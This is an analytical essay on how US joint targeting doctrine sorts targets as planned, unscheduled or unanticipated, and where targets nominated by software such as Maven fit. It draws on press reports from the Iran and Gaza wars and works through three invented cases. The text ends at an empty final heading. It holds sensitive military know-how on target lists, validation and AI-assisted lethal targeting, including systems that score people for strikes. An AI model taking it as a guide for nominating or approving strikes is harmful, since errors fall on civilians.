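# Whether targets nominated by software count as planned or unanticipated under joint doctrine

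## How joint doctrine sorts targets

Joint doctrine is the written guidance under which the United States armed services operate together. Its volume on targeting, *Joint Publication 3-60*, comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the services' senior officers, and covers targeting from a commander's first statement of aims to the assessment of a strike's results. Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The 2018 edition sorts targets mainly by how early planners selected them. The timing matters because staff have less time to check a target that turns up at short notice.

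Targeting software complicates the scheme because it can propose new candidates or re-rank old ones at any time. A machine nomination is a candidate target that software has proposed or re-ranked and that no human has yet decided on. Whether it counts as planned or unanticipated depends first on the doctrine's wording, which includes more than two categories.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander may engage or act against. It can be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organization or something virtual (intangible). Nonviolent actions, such as a cyberspace operation or a broadcast meant to sway enemy fighters, go through the same process as a bombing.

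### The commander, the cycle and the daily order

A joint force commander commands forces from several services in one operation. Component commanders, typically for air, land, maritime and special operations forces, work under this officer and do much of the research on targets. The joint force commander sets objectives, ranks priorities, and approves the target lists or delegates their approval. Regional headquarters, known as geographic combatant commands, keep target databases for their standing plans and can normally give a subordinate joint force commander an initial list of targets for the area.

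The joint targeting cycle is the routine that links the commander's objectives to strikes. It has six phases:

1. The commander issues objectives and guidance.
2. Staffs develop and rank targets.
3. Staffs match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
4. The commander decides, and the components assign forces.
5. Units plan the missions and carry them out.
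6. Analysts assess the results.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the targeting cycle as neither time-constrained nor rigidly sequential. Its phases overlap, so a staff may assess one strike while developing the target for another.

The air tasking order sets a more definite timeline. It assigns air units their missions for a set period, usually 24 hours. At least five of these orders usually exist at once. Staff are assessing one that is over, units are flying today's, planners are writing tomorrow's, targeting staff are working on targets and attack plans for the day after, and strategists are examining objectives for 72 hours ahead and beyond. A target that enters the ordinary process today would normally appear in an order two or more days away. To hit it sooner, someone has to change an order that planners have already written or crews are already flying.

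In practice, "the current cycle" customarily means 24 hours, but a commander who ran a shorter or longer cycle would change that boundary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that current operations are "usually the current 24-hour execution period", but they define targets of opportunity by reference to the current joint targeting cycle. That cycle has flexible time horizons and no fixed length, unlike the air tasking cycle, whose time horizons are fixed.

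### Two categories and four types

The 2018 edition divides targeting into two categories. Deliberate targeting develops, approves and schedules planned targets ahead of the current cycle. Dynamic targeting is faster and handles targets of opportunity during the current cycle. These targets meet the commander's criteria but were not selected for action in that cycle. Each category contains two types of target.

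Planned targets are known to exist, and planners have prepared action against them. A scheduled target is a planned target that forces will engage at a specific time, such as an ammunition depot that two aircraft will bomb at three o'clock tomorrow morning. An on-call target is a planned target with no set time for engagement, because the commander expects to locate it early enough to carry out the plan. A mobile missile launcher is a typical case. Planners know the enemy has it, choose a weapon, keep aircraft ready and wait for the launcher to leave its shelter.

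Among targets of opportunity, an unscheduled target is one that planners know about and have on a list of validated targets, but did not select for the current cycle. A listed radar station that has been silent for a month and starts transmitting this afternoon would be unscheduled. An unanticipated target is unknown or not expected to be present, and is on no list of validated targets. An example is a mortar team that sets up in an orchard overnight.

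The two processes overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that staffs plan against on-call targets through deliberate targeting but normally execute through dynamic targeting, so the missile launcher is a planned target that forces will probably strike through dynamic targeting. Scheduled targets also pass through the steps of dynamic targeting (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) at the moment of execution. For scheduled targets, these steps confirm earlier decisions and occasionally lead to a change or cancellation.

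Joint doctrine contrasts planned targets with targets of opportunity, which are either unscheduled or unanticipated. The pair "planned or unanticipated" therefore leaves out unscheduled targets, which the staff may know well. A target can be unscheduled because nobody nominated it for the current cycle, because it was nominated but did not make the commander's prioritized list, or because planners did not expect it to be available. It can still become worth striking during the cycle if its priority, access to it or the permissions attached to it change.

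This omission matters for targets nominated by software. When software re-ranks a target already on the list of validated targets, it moves up a target that the commander's staff examined earlier, perhaps months earlier. Classing that target as unanticipated would be a plain error under the 2018 wording.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call timing "the primary factor" in whether deliberate or dynamic targeting applies. A target's size, danger and military value do not affect that choice. None of the four definitions mentions who or what found the target, so nomination by software does not by itself determine the label.

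The Joint Chiefs also warn that neither category "is indicative of the target to be engaged". The category depends on the planning phase in which staffs identify the target and act on it. For example, a bridge might be a scheduled target on Thursday, with aircraft due at noon. Cloud cancels the mission, and planners leave the bridge out of Friday's plan. On Friday an armored column heads for it, and the commander wants it destroyed within the hour. The same bridge is now an unscheduled target. People blur this distinction in everyday speech, and even the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a lesson on how to engage "dynamic and time sensitive targets", as if dynamic were a kind of target.

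The chapter states that "with the exception of unanticipated targets, all targets should flow from deliberate targeting." An unscheduled target should therefore already have a file and a validation when it enters the fast process. Only an unanticipated target may lack them. The word "should" makes this a norm, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not quantify. A force that processed most of its strikes as unanticipated targets would reverse the norm without violating any definition.

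Urgency is separate from these categories. A time-sensitive target is one that the joint force commander has validated as needing an immediate response, because it endangers friendly forces or offers a valuable, fleeting opportunity. Forces usually engage such targets through dynamic targeting, but the Joint Chiefs insist that staffs anticipate and plan for them. Their example is mobile ballistic missiles, which are "normally known but not located". A chart in the 2018 edition applies the time-sensitive label to both categories, along with the labels "sensitive" and "component-critical". A sensitive target is one whose planned strike needs review by the President or the Secretary of Defense. A component-critical target matters greatly to a component commander, but the joint force commander has not approved it as time-sensitive. A target that software flags as urgent may therefore belong to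 any of the four types.

### The lists a target climbs

The difference between an unscheduled and an unanticipated target depends partly on lists, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out six of them.

| List | What it holds | How a target gets onto it |
|---|---|---|
| Target development nomination list | Entities that meet basic criteria and need further research | Someone identifies a potential target and nominates it for development |
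| Candidate target list | Entities in development that nobody has validated | Research reaches the intermediate standard and passes the command's quality control |
| Joint target list | Validated targets without restrictions | Validation |
| Restricted target list | Validated targets with limits on what forces may do to them | Validation, with the restrictions recorded |
| Target nomination list | Validated targets that one organization proposes for a set period | A component, agency or staff nominates them from the joint or restricted list |
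| Joint integrated prioritized target list (the "prioritized list") | Ranked targets for that period | The joint force commander, or a delegate, approves the merged nominations |

Suppose an analyst notices a workshop where the enemy repairs rocket launchers. The analyst puts it forward for development and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages for the intelligence, operational and legal information on that one entity. Development has basic, intermediate and advanced stages, each with a minimum set of data. The advanced stage supplies the detail a strike needs, such as exact aimpoints. When the workshop meets the intermediate standard, it becomes a candidate target.

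Two checks may follow. One is vetting, an optional intelligence review of whether the file describes the target correctly. The joint force commander starts it, with support from intelligence agencies, for targets that have a high risk of being mischaracterized or that may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the review is unfavorable.

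Validation is the check that a target meets the commander's objectives and guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when units may use force. A validation board or similar body normally does it. The chapter refers to validating "all vetted candidate targets", although it makes vetting optional, while the glossary refers to all candidate targets. The glossary's version fits the rest of the scheme better. On that reading, a target can reach the joint target list once it is confirmed to meet the legal and command criteria, without an outside intelligence review of its identity.

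Once validated, the workshop goes on the joint target list or, if the commander attaches conditions, on the restricted target list. A restriction might forbid cluster munitions or require the force to consult a particular agency first. The no-strike list is not part of this sequence. Its entries are not targets but places and objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and the embassies of countries outside the conflict.

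A validated target may stay on its list indefinitely. For it to be struck in a given period, a component commander, a national agency, a supporting command or the joint force commander's own staff has to nominate it. Staff, usually in the air component, merge the nominations into a draft prioritized list, which the joint force commander can approve, reject or change. A draft often holds more targets than the available forces can strike, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. Because the line is an estimate, forces may not reach every target above it and may strike some below it.

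The four types do not clearly cover a target that makes the prioritized list but falls below the cut line. Such a target may have no mission against it, so it hardly counts as "planned". It also does not exactly fit any of the three routes to "unscheduled", because the second covers only targets that failed to make the list. It probably fits the broader definition of a target of opportunity, which is one not selected for action in the current cycle.

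"Nomination" can mean proposing an entity for research, early in the process, or proposing a validated target for action in a particular period, near the end. The folder, quality control, any vetting, and validation come between the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the word even more loosely, since component commanders also nominate targets for the joint and restricted lists. In the Joint Targeting School's exercises, students first create target development nominations, then nominate targets to the joint and restricted lists, and in the next exercise nominate targets from those lists to a draft prioritized list.

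A claim that software "nominated" a hundred targets can therefore mean that it listed a hundred entities for analysts to research, with nearly all the human checks still to come. It can also mean that the software put forward a hundred validated targets for tomorrow's order. In that case most of the checks are done, and the remaining steps are to decide priority and resources and to confirm the targets at execution. Readers need to know which step the writer meant before they ask whether the targets were planned.

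The chapter and the glossary also define unscheduled and unanticipated targets differently. In the chapter, an unscheduled target is known and is on the joint or restricted target list, while an unanticipated target is unknown or unexpected and is on neither. The glossary doesn't mention the lists. It defines an unscheduled target as a target of opportunity that is known to exist, and an unanticipated target as one that was unknown or not expected to exist. Suppose the commander wants to strike the rocket workshop today, while it is still on the candidate list, researched but not validated. Analysts know it exists, so it is unscheduled under the glossary's definition. It doesn't meet the chapter's definition of unscheduled, because it is on neither list of validated targets. It also fits the "unanticipated" category poorly, because someone has already spent a week filling its folder.

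The 2018 text does not settle the case. The workshop would be unanticipated if the chapter's list test took priority and unscheduled if knowledge did. The same ambiguity would apply to an entity that software proposed last week and that analysts are still researching, so the choice of test affects how machine nominations are classified.

### How the wording changed

The four-part scheme is older than the current names. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) divided targets into "planned" and "immediate". Planned targets were scheduled or on-call, as they are now. Immediate targets were those that staffs had identified too late, or had not selected in time, for the normal process. They were either "unplanned", meaning known to exist but not detected, located or selected early enough, or "unanticipated", meaning unknown or unexpected.

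Five years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) replaced the two headings with the names of two processes, "deliberate" and "dynamic" targeting. It paired deliberate targeting with planned targets and dynamic targeting with targets of opportunity. The edition dropped "immediate targets" as a heading but kept "unplanned" and "unanticipated" under "dynamic". Dynamic targeting also covered changes to planned targets. This matters for software that keeps revising a list, because an adjustment to a planned target could go through the dynamic process even if the target surprised no one.

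The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* followed in 2013 and was revised in 2018. The 2018 glossary records "unscheduled target" as the replacement for "unplanned target" in the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms. The newer term is more accurate because such a target is not on the current schedule, but the staff knows about it and may have studied and planned for it at length.

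The role of the target lists also changed. In 2002 and 2007, the Joint Chiefs gave targets on the joint target lists of an operation's plan as examples of planned targets, and their definitions of "unplanned" and "unanticipated" did not mention lists. By 2018, the chapter used membership of the joint or restricted target list to distinguish unscheduled targets from unanticipated ones, so a listed target can be a target of opportunity. Under the 2018 wording, being on the joint target list means only that a target has been validated. It is planned only if someone has also prepared action against it, though a reader who learned the scheme from the older editions could easily assume that every listed target is planned.

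### NATO's text and the edition now in force

NATO's own doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9), replaced an earlier edition in November 2021 after the member nations approved it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct US commanders in a multinational command to follow alliance doctrine that the United States has ratified. If the United States has not ratified a doctrine or procedure, commanders should evaluate it and follow it as far as it applies and agrees with US law, regulations and doctrine. The four American types therefore do not automatically govern a NATO operation. A US officer on an allied staff would have to start from the allied text when classifying a target nominated by software, and an argument that relies on a single American term such as "unscheduled" might not hold there.

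The 2018 edition may no longer be the American text in force. Under the schedule it describes for joint doctrine, revision begins three and a half years after publication and finishes within five years of signature, which would have produced a successor by 2023. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, lists 3-60 among the current publications under the title *Joint Targeting*. The chart gives no edition date, and the entry's link opens only for holders of a military access card. A newer edition may well exist but be closed to the public.

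The Joint Targeting School's August 2026 syllabus offers some indirect evidence of current practice. It cites Joint Publication 3-60 without a date, but it also cites version D of the Chairman's instruction on target development standards, whereas the Joint Chiefs had aligned the 2018 edition of the publication with version B. The detailed rules for building a target file have evidently changed, but the course still teaches the same sequence: development nominations, vetting, validation, the joint and restricted target lists, and the prioritized list. The syllabus never mentions deliberate targeting and defines none of the four types, so this sequence is a more reliable basis for describing current practice than the exact 2018 wording of "unscheduled" and "unanticipated".

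## What targeting software nominates and how its lists change

Software can feed into the sequence of target development, validation and listing at several points. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built largely by Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staffs choose targets and the means to strike them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort drone footage by machine. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that every US combatant command had licenses for Maven by early 2026. The study adds that Maven holds both finished targets and targets still in development, so an entry in Maven is not necessarily on the joint target list.

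### From a detection to a suggested strike

The chain often starts when a computer-vision model labels a shape in a satellite or drone image as a launcher, a radar or a truck. Such models can attach a confidence figure to each label, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that the models sometimes assign high confidence to a wrong label.

The software then looks for other data about the same object. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, from March 2026, gives the example of an Iranian writing on Telegram that a missile launcher has just driven past the house. Maven can correlate that message with satellite data on emissions from Iranian military radios. Together, the two clues make the launcher a stronger candidate than either would alone.

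The object may also match a record that analysts already hold. US databases can give each entity a unique identifier, so a match links the new detection to an existing file and any research and approvals in it. Without a match, someone has to open a new file. A mistaken match would attach an old validation to the wrong object.

Each target then gets a score or a rank, and public descriptions of this step mix two quantities, confidence and priority. Confidence is the likelihood that the object matches its label, and priority is how much a strike would matter. The Economist reports that Maven and similar tools give each target a confidence level that depends on the underlying data. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes lists that commanders can generate by type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank by strategic importance. A rising score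 may therefore mean that the evidence has improved, that the target has become more valuable, or both, but only better evidence is a reason to trust the identification more.

Finally, the software suggests how to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a target and proposes courses of action, including munitions and directions of attack. According to Klare's account of Stanley's talk, a commander can pick the target and the strike package by clicking on a screen. In the Army's version, Maven sends the target data and fire order to an artillery unit once a human approves. After the strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

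The software does not issue an approved target at any point in this chain. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense institute RUSI, algorithms do not simply turn raw data into a finalized, approved target profile. A machine nomination can still look more finished than it is, because a new detection may appear on screen with a suggested munition and aircraft before any analyst has opened a target folder.

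### Vision models and language models

Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, do different work, though press coverage of the Iran war often treated them as a single thing. Vision models find objects in imagery, while a language model works with text and records. Claude did not identify objects in Maven, according to The Economist.

Sources agree less about what Claude did do. Klare writes that the Pentagon merged it with Maven in late 2024 and that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. *AI in Iran*, an analysis by the defense market research firm Forecast International, describes Claude as a late addition that coordinates other modules and does not itself recommend targets, though it calls its own account of Maven's structure somewhat speculative. The two accounts are compatible if Claude translated a commander's request into a query and other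 software did the ranking, but that is a guess.

A vision model can add an object that nobody had on file, whereas a model that sorts an existing list can only reorder it, and this difference matters for classification. The existing list may still include entries that nobody has validated. The sorting model can also be replaced during the war. The Pentagon barred Anthropic after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to take over the role. A different model could rank the same targets differently even if nothing on the ground had changed.

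### Israel's target banks

Israel's counterpart is the target bank, a stock of targets that Military Intelligence builds before a war. During the 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006, generals complained that the bank was empty. Israel later created a directorate to prevent a repeat. RUSI wrote in 2024 that the directorate's hundreds of soldiers and analysts combine drone footage, intercepted communications and other data to produce targets ahead of any conflict.

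A military source told Ynet that each team in the directorate covers one category, such as senior commanders or missile stockpiles, and that the number of targets had grown by hundreds of percent since the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025 (*This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*). According to Israeli military figures in The Jerusalem Post (2026), more than 5,000 targets were added. The Economist reports that when American planners met their Israeli counterparts before the 2026 war, they found that the Israeli target bank already listed the munitions needed for each target.

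It is unclear how much of this bank came from software. *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, quotes the Israeli military's position that its information systems are "merely tools". NPR (2026) could not confirm a Financial Times report that Israel had built its Iranian bank from traffic-camera footage and billions of data points. The press has described two systems for Gaza in more detail. As Ynet's *The first AI war* summarizes them, Gospel identifies buildings that militants use, while Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 and marks anyone above a threshold as a military target. A one-point rise in a person's score can therefore be enough to get them marked.

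Targeting software can also help locate people who are already targets, without nominating anyone new. In *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), Israeli officials described a classified AI platform that searches stolen data for clues to where Iran's leaders are and how they behave. The joint war plan already included an opening strike on Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and his closest advisers, and planners changed only the hour when late intelligence showed that a meeting had moved from evening to morning. In June 2025, Israeli forces redirected missiles in flight as commanders who were already targets moved.

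Israel also adds targets after a war begins. The directorate then reorganizes as a "Target Center", which updates the list during the campaign and sometimes shortly before an operation. Ynet reported on March 8, eight days into the war, that Israeli forces had struck dozens of targets that nobody had previously defined as objectives. That is a small number compared with a target bank of thousands, which suggests that most of the early strikes drew on prewar work.

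### How many people, how many targets

The staffing claims for Maven are hard to compare. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development in that corps, has cited a classified study in which staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. The first claim is a hundredfold reduction and the second a tenfold one, perhaps because planning a whole operation involves much more than targeting. A European general told The Economist that output was rising from ten targets a day to 300, with the aim of reaching 3,000.

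O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign with Maven's help. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Even such a high rate does not by itself show that software found the targets late, because the ordinary air tasking cycle already handles hundreds of targets at a time. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, attribute the scale of the strikes to decades of accumulated data. In March, Chatham House considered it unclear exactly how the US was using Maven in Iran.

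Target lists can also run out and be refilled. By July 2026 the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". That same month Israeli Military Intelligence enlarged its own target bank in preparation for an Iranian attack, according to the news site Walla's *הימים הקרובים יהיו קריטיים* (2026). The same thing had happened faster in Gaza. According to Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Israel's chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By day 35 the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel credits AI with closing the gap. The totals fit that argument, but they don't separate targets that software proposed from those that analysts found or commanders approved under looser rules.

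### How often lists change, and who promotes an entry

There seems to be no public figure for how often Maven recalculates a ranking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe systems of this kind as continuously updating their data, in real time or close to it, and Klare says a new list can follow a damage report in a "matter of minutes." Neither account gives a refresh interval, so a ranking could change every few seconds or only when a user asks for it.

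The formal American list changes far more slowly. In the standard air tasking timeline, staff lock the prioritized list 36 hours before execution begins, so a target's score could change many times between the lock and the strike without altering the commander's approved list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staffs had recently done most of the work behind that list in Excel and PowerPoint, and that different commands sometimes held different versions. If a target moves to the no-strike list, someone working from an old copy may not know. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software to make late changes easier, but the system they propose for the air tasking cycle does not yet exist.

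Software can re-sort a target list repeatedly without correcting outdated records in it. One Israeli analyst told The Economist that the military periodically "revalidated" its Gaza targets, but not often enough to notice when Hamas had left a building and families had moved in. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, appears to have had a similar cause. Forecast International notes that the school had been fenced off from the neighboring military base between 2013 and 2016, but American target data still showed it as part of the base. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, according to O'Connor.

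The Economist reports that humans approve each target in both the American and Israeli forces, except in extreme circumstances such as air defense against many incoming projectiles. Like "nominate", "approve" is ambiguous and could mean validation, a place on the prioritized list, or permission to strike. The public record does not show which of these steps a click in Maven completes, what rank the person clicking holds, how many machine nominations people reject, or whether an approved entry passes automatically to the joint target list. Even less is known about who moves an output into Israel's target bank, though the same European general said that Israel gives its software more autonomy to generate targets "than I would ever have been given".

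### What Appendix B says about automation

The 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-60 has an appendix on targeting automation that is broadly favorable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call automation "decision support technology" and tell commanders to automate steps of the targeting cycle where possible, for both deliberate and dynamic targeting. They note that many parts of the process already run on software, although no single tool covers all of it. One program they describe, the Joint Targeting Toolbox, helps with "the nomination of relevant targets for attack". Software-assisted nomination was thus already familiar in 2018, two years before the XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the Maven Smart System.

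The appendix also specifies that the Modernized Integrated Database, a national intelligence database, holds all target lists and no-strike lists. The Joint Chiefs want the targeting community to share standard data and not rely on local databases. On a plain reading, an entry in another application does not by itself put a target on the joint target list.

In the appendix, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that certain processes are "not conducive to automation", particularly those that involve rapidly changing or perishable data. For example, a system might automatically pull in weather data and pass it to a user who does not understand its weaknesses or know whether a weather specialist has reviewed it. The user could then make a risky decision based on inaccurate or expired information. The Joint Chiefs describe automation as "not a replacement for human thinking" and advise consulting experts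 on whether the automated data suit the purpose.

This seems to conflict with an earlier passage, which calls automating the flow of information "even more critical" for emerging or fleeting targets, whose data go out of date fastest. The two passages are consistent if the earlier one concerns moving information quickly and the later one concerns trusting it without review. But the Joint Chiefs do not set an age at which target data expire or say whether a change in a machine's ranking affects a target's category.

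### Three test cases

The three cases below are invented, but the software in each has abilities that the press or analysts have attributed to real systems. In all three, the software has nominated a target and US joint doctrine applies.

**Case A** is an ammunition depot. Analysts researched it in the spring, a board validated it, and it has been on the joint target list without restrictions for four months. Nobody nominated it for today's cycle, and planners have assigned no aircraft or weapon to it. At nine in the morning, new imagery shows trucks loading at the gate. The software raises the depot's priority score from 40 to 85 out of 100, which moves it from 212th place to sixth. Its location and function have not changed, and nobody has re-examined the surrounding area since validation. Commanders also face this situation without software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall General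 Tommy Franks's frustration in 2003 at waiting three or four days to hit known targets that had suddenly become priorities.

**Case B** is a mobile missile launcher. The commander has ordered forces to find and strike launchers of this type, and intelligence staff believe the enemy has about thirty. Planners have chosen a weapon that works against the type and keep two aircraft on alert. But they have no file on this particular launcher and did not expect to find one where it is. At ten past two, a vision model detects it beside a quarry that is not on any target list. The software links the detection to military radio emissions, reports 90 percent confidence and suggests using one of the waiting aircraft. The launcher may leave within the hour. Defense sources have described this kind of work to the trade press. Egozi's *AI-Powered Target Bank Warfare* reports that the US and Israel use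 AI to build real-time banks of "pop-up" targets in Iran.

**Case C** is a six-story apartment block that has never been on a target list or the no-strike list. At six on Monday morning the software flags it as a command post because two phones that it associates with enemy officers have connected from inside. It keeps flagging the block every hour, and by Thursday morning it has done so 72 times, with a confidence score that drifts between 55 and 70. Every flag rests on the same two phones, without confirmation from a second source. Families live in the building. No analyst has opened a folder on it, and nobody has vetted or validated it as a target. At six on Thursday an officer first notices the entry and asks whether forces can strike the block that day.

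## The view that a target's place on the approved lists decides

Under the most literal reading of the 2018 doctrine, the apartment block in Case C is unanticipated because nobody has yet validated it or put it on a target list.

On this view, nomination by software does not by itself determine a target's category. A target is planned once people have validated it and prepared action against it. It is unscheduled if it is on a list of validated targets but nobody selected it for the current cycle, and unanticipated if it is not on any such list. No named writer appears to defend this view outright, but it adds very little to the text of joint doctrine.

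### From the definitions to a label

A raw detection is not yet a target under the joint definition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it an "emerging target" once it meets enough criteria for someone to evaluate it. Staff may then match it to a target they have already planned to strike, send it through dynamic targeting, or pass it to deliberate targeting. They may also keep watching it, discard it, or put it on the no-strike list. A new machine nomination belongs at this stage, before any of the four labels applies.

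The passage on unanticipated targets gives this reading its best support. The Joint Chiefs write that staff must evaluate "the candidate target" to decide how and when to engage it. Some candidates need a strike in the current cycle, and staff develop and validate the others for one of the two lists. The word "candidate" implies that staff may already have started work on an unanticipated target. That favors calling the half-researched rocket workshop unanticipated, although the glossary's test of knowledge still counts against this.

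The list test also removes the need to decide what the military "knows", because it depends on a dated human decision. In Case C the software has held a record of the apartment block since Monday, but no officer noticed it until Thursday. If an unread database entry counts as knowledge, almost nothing that software has flagged could be unanticipated.

Decisions to add or remove targets should leave records. The Joint Chiefs require "responsive and verifiable" procedures for making these changes. The intelligence staff normally manages the candidate target list and the operations staff manages the joint and restricted lists, so a newly validated target moves from one section's list to another's. The target folder should show why it moved. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, staff must cite sources in the folder, for example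 to show that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store. An investigator could check who validated a target, when, and on what evidence, which would be much easier than establishing afterwards what a whole headquarters had expected to find.

The Army's wording supports the list test less. *Army Targeting* (2023) defines an unanticipated target as one that is unknown or not expected to exist in the area, and the definition does not mention lists. The manual keeps the older word "unplanned" for unscheduled targets. But it also describes joint validation as the approval of candidate targets to the joint or restricted target list, so validating a target and listing it are a single act. The Army warns that the deliberate and dynamic categories "do not directly correlate to operations at the tactical echelons". The list test therefore suits a joint headquarters better than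 a brigade.

A 2024 edition of Joint Publication 3-60 has succeeded the 2018 edition. Rodriguez (2024), in *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, cites it for much the same definition of planned targets, so that part of the scheme seems to remain. Rodriguez does not quote the newer definition of an unanticipated target, so the 2024 edition may or may not keep the list test.

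### What a targeting board approves

Army units already separate targets that a board approved in advance from those that come up later. A targeting coordination board is a meeting at which staff present targets and plans for the commander's approval. A brigade commander chairs the board or, often, delegates that to the executive officer, and a military lawyer attends. In the Army's sample slides, the board reviews the next targeting cycle, refines the one after that, approves the third and gives guidance for the fourth. With 24-hour cycles, it would approve action about three days ahead. Commanders can choose much shorter cycles, sometimes only 6 to 12 hours long.

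The joint version of the board reviews the prioritized list and, if the joint force commander delegates the power, validates targets for the joint and restricted lists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the board is "concerned with future operations, not the current battle." Changes on the day of execution normally go through the operations staff, and component commanders can usually make them within the joint force commander's guidance.

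According to Rodriguez, an Army warrant officer, the people who control a division's airspace and fires should receive a board-approved target with its airspace already planned and a sensor and a weapon assigned. They may have to arrange the airspace on the spot for unplanned and unanticipated targets. Rodriguez complains that some divisions' planning tables leave out the trigger for the strike, the position of the firing unit or even the enemy's approximate location. A target in such a table has a board's approval but very little prepared action, and on the literal reading it needs both to count as planned.

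The U.S. Army's *Fighting the Enemy Not the Plan* describes an exercise in which III Armored Corps used "targeting refinement boards" to update priorities and redirect fires during a 24-hour air tasking cycle already under way. Board approval alone therefore doesn't make a target planned. If a refinement board picks a listed depot at noon for a strike at four, the depot is still unscheduled because nobody had selected it when the cycle began.

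In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, Odom reports that divisions in repeated exercises dropped their deliberate plan on the day and found and struck targets dynamically. Odom, a retired brigadier general who mentors headquarters in these exercises, adds that divisions do not track damage assessments separately for the two processes, so they cannot tell which one produced a result. This is a weakness in the case for the list test, because a label that an investigator could check in principle is of little use if units do not record it.

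Odom also argues that doctrine leaves the terms themselves unclear. An unanticipated target could be one missing from the commander's list of high-payoff targets, or one on that list that turns up somewhere unexpected. The 2018 chapter partly resolves this, because under it a target on the joint or restricted list is not unanticipated, wherever it appears. But a high-payoff list ranks the targets whose loss would help the commander most, and its entries can be broad categories, so a place on it may not mean that anyone validated a particular object.

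Odom's other hard case is a target that planners selected but that a different sensor finds and a different weapon hits. Under the literal reading, it would probably still count as planned. On-call targets stay planned even when forces strike them dynamically, so a late change of aircraft should not change the target's category.

### The three cases

The ammunition depot in **Case A** is unscheduled, because it is listed but nobody selected it for today. Its jump in the ranking changes its priority, but the software cannot select it. If the commander approves the depot for a later cycle and planners assign aircraft and a time, it becomes a scheduled target. The label does not show whether anyone has rechecked the surrounding area since validation.

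The launcher in **Case B** is unanticipated because nobody had validated it and it is on no list. This is the view's most awkward result, since forces were ready for launchers of this type. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe deliberate targeting as a process that ends with validated targets on the joint or restricted list. A launcher that never went through that process cannot be on-call in the strict sense, however ready the aircraft are.

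That answer could change because U.S. Army doctrine tells staff to treat mass-produced equipment, such as tanks and trucks, as part of a larger target. If the enemy's missile battalion were on the joint target list as an organization, each of its launchers might count as part of a listed target. Someone would still have to show that the launcher beside the quarry belonged to that battalion, which a 90 percent confidence score for "launcher" does not establish.

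The apartment block in Case C starts as unanticipated, but that can change. The table assumes a fast staff, an air tasking day that begins at 6 a.m., and a prioritized list that closes 36 hours before that.

| When | What people have done | Label on the literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to early Thursday | Nothing, while the software flags the block 72 times | None yet, because nobody has considered action |
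| Thursday, 6 a.m. | An officer asks about a strike that day | Unanticipated |
| Friday, noon | Analysts have built a folder, and a board has validated the block with restrictions | Unscheduled, if forces strike before Sunday |
| Saturday evening | The commander has approved it for Sunday, and planners have assigned aircraft, a weapon and a time | Scheduled, and therefore planned |

The building is the same throughout, and the evidence may still be the same two phones. But by Saturday, analysts have written down their evidence, a board has considered it, and the commander has chosen the target over others. These steps give several people a chance to object before the strike and put their decisions on file, though they don't guarantee that the block is a command post.

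The officer could still ask for a strike on Thursday. The Joint Chiefs require validation in dynamic targeting too, so forces must check even an unanticipated target before striking it. On the literal reading, a quick validation on Thursday afternoon would not turn the block into a planned target, because the label depends on what people had done before the cycle started. Outsiders cannot fully compare the two routes because the detailed procedures for the faster one are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual for all four services whose distribution is restricted.

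### Lists that change in seconds

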